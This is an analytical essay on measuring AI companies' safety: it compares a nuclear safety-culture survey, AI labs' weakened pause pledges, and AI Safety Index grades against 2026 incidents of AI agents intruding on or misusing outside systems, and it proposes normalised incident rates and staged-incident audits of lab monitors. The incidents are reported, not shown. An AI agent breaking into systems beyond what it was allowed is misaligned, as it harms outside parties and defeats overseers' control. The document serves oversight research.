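Nuclear regulators have better outcome data than epidemiologists, since American plants report their problems in a standard form. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used these data to test whether plants with a stronger safety culture, meaning the staff's shared beliefs and habits about safety, had fewer problems. In a 2010 survey, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The paper compared each site's average rating with 11 performance measures from that year and the next. The table gives some of the correlations, with those not statistically significant in brackets.

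| Measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | (−0.21) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | (−0.22) |
| Accidents that injured workers | (0.01) | (−0.25) |

Sites with better survey scores did significantly better on six measures in the same year and seven of 11 in the next, but only three measures were significant in both years. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so it is unlikely to explain that many, even though some of the measures overlap. The relationships are still fairly weak. If survey scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that the site with the better score had fewer shutdowns the next year in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

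Some questions predicted outcomes much better than others. Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average answer of 6.54 out of 7, and this group of questions predicted very little. As with publishing a safety framework, good and bad organisations gave almost the same answer. Sites that scored high on whether colleagues promptly identified and reported problems had clearly fewer complaints to the regulator a year later, with a correlation of −0.48.

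Morrow and colleagues worked for the American regulator and an industry body, which gave them data a foreign observer would not have had. They surveyed staff only once and warned that their results could not prove cause and effect. No site had a severe accident in those two years, so the survey predicted only smaller problems, and it may or may not predict disasters. An assessor embedded in an AI lab could run a similar survey, but a foreign government could not realistically expect candid answers from DeepSeek's or OpenAI's staff.

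### Promises to pause

AI companies' promises are harder to check than nuclear plants' performance, partly because the companies can change what they promised. Compliance with the Seoul safety commitments was already patchy in 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped a more demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

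The same four companies had also gradually dropped bans on military use of their models. Military use is separate from accidents, but the reversal is further evidence that these companies change their policies when circumstances change.

The retreat does not show that the companies had become careless in testing or monitoring. A company might sincerely conclude that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead, as in the race models of Fudenberg and Koh. But anyone who relied on the old pledges should now expect less of similar ones. Companies can weaken a pledge before it binds them, so an observer may never find out whether they would have kept it. A law requiring a company to follow its published framework does not solve this problem if the company can revise the framework first.

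In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. According to the institute, these proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those definitions, nobody could show that a company had broken its promise. Mandel and Barnes similarly could not check about 20% of the Canadian forecasts that included numbers, because the analysts had described the events too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they had happened.

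Counting only broken promises would favour companies that made no promises. Mistral and DeepSeek had published no safety framework when the institute collected its evidence, so they had no framework commitments to weaken. A fairer record would list each company's specific promises with dates, and report how many it made and what share it kept.

### AI Safety Index grades and the incident record

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 AI Safety Index on 3 June, before any of that year's break-ins by AI agents became public. The scores can therefore serve as a forecast of which companies would have trouble. The table compares the scores with the number of 2026 incidents in which each company's agents are publicly known to have intruded on or misused outside systems.

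| Company | Index score | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.33–0.88 | 0 |

The count leaves out the agents in the British institute's test because the developers were not running them. It treats the Google model's entry into three companies as one incident. OpenAI's count would be much higher if it included every case of misbehaviour the company has published.

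The correlation between score and incidents is +0.90, so companies with better grades tended to have more reported incidents. They may not be more dangerous. Differences in reporting are an obvious possible explanation, as they were for the first COVID-19 studies, which seemed to show that preparation was harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI searched their old runs and published what they found. Capability may also confound the comparison, as age did in the COVID-19 studies, and companies differ in how many agents they run and how often they test them on hacking.

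An observer can also overcorrect for unreported incidents. If we assume that every company that reports no incidents has had many, the Index will look accurate whether or not it is. Treating each published incident as a sign of care would be circular, because the Index already gives companies credit for reporting incidents. The leading companies may actually have more accidents, for instance because they give powerful agents more freedom, and good documents would not prevent that.

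A fair test would need the number of incidents per unit of use. American nuclear regulators already work this way, counting unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. For AI agents, the unit could be a million runs, but a hacking test is riskier than routine coding, so an analyst would have to adjust for the kind of work. The method from the pandemic study can be adapted:

ratio = incidents / Σ_i (r_i × n_i)

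Here r_i is the industry's average number of incidents per million runs of type i, and n_i is how many million runs of that type the lab carried out. Suppose the industry averages 20 incidents per million hacking tests and one per million coding runs. The first lab in the table has more incidents but does better for the work it carries out. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Hacking tests | Coding runs | Expected incidents | Actual incidents | Ratio |
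|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lab | 1 million | 10 million | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Second lab | 0.1 million | 3 million | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |

The law would have to require companies to report incidents, including near misses, under a shared definition. Even then, companies could report only the incidents they noticed. An auditor could estimate what share a lab notices by planting staged incidents in its records. If the lab's monitors caught six out of ten staged incidents and the lab reported 12 real ones, the auditor could estimate that about 20 had occurred, provided that the staged incidents were as hard to spot as real ones.

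Nine companies is also a small sample, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. The nuclear survey, which covered 63 sites, found no correlation that strong. If AI grades predict incidents about as well as that survey predicted shutdowns, a comparison using one year of data would probably miss the relationship. Researchers would need several years of data, more companies, or separate figures for teams within each company.

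Regulators in Europe, California and New York could begin to assemble such data, because developers must report serious incidents to them. But developers have to report only the gravest cases, and regulators would also need to collect usage figures, which they could publish without naming companies. Chinese regulators would have to collect the same figures before anyone could fairly compare American and Chinese labs.
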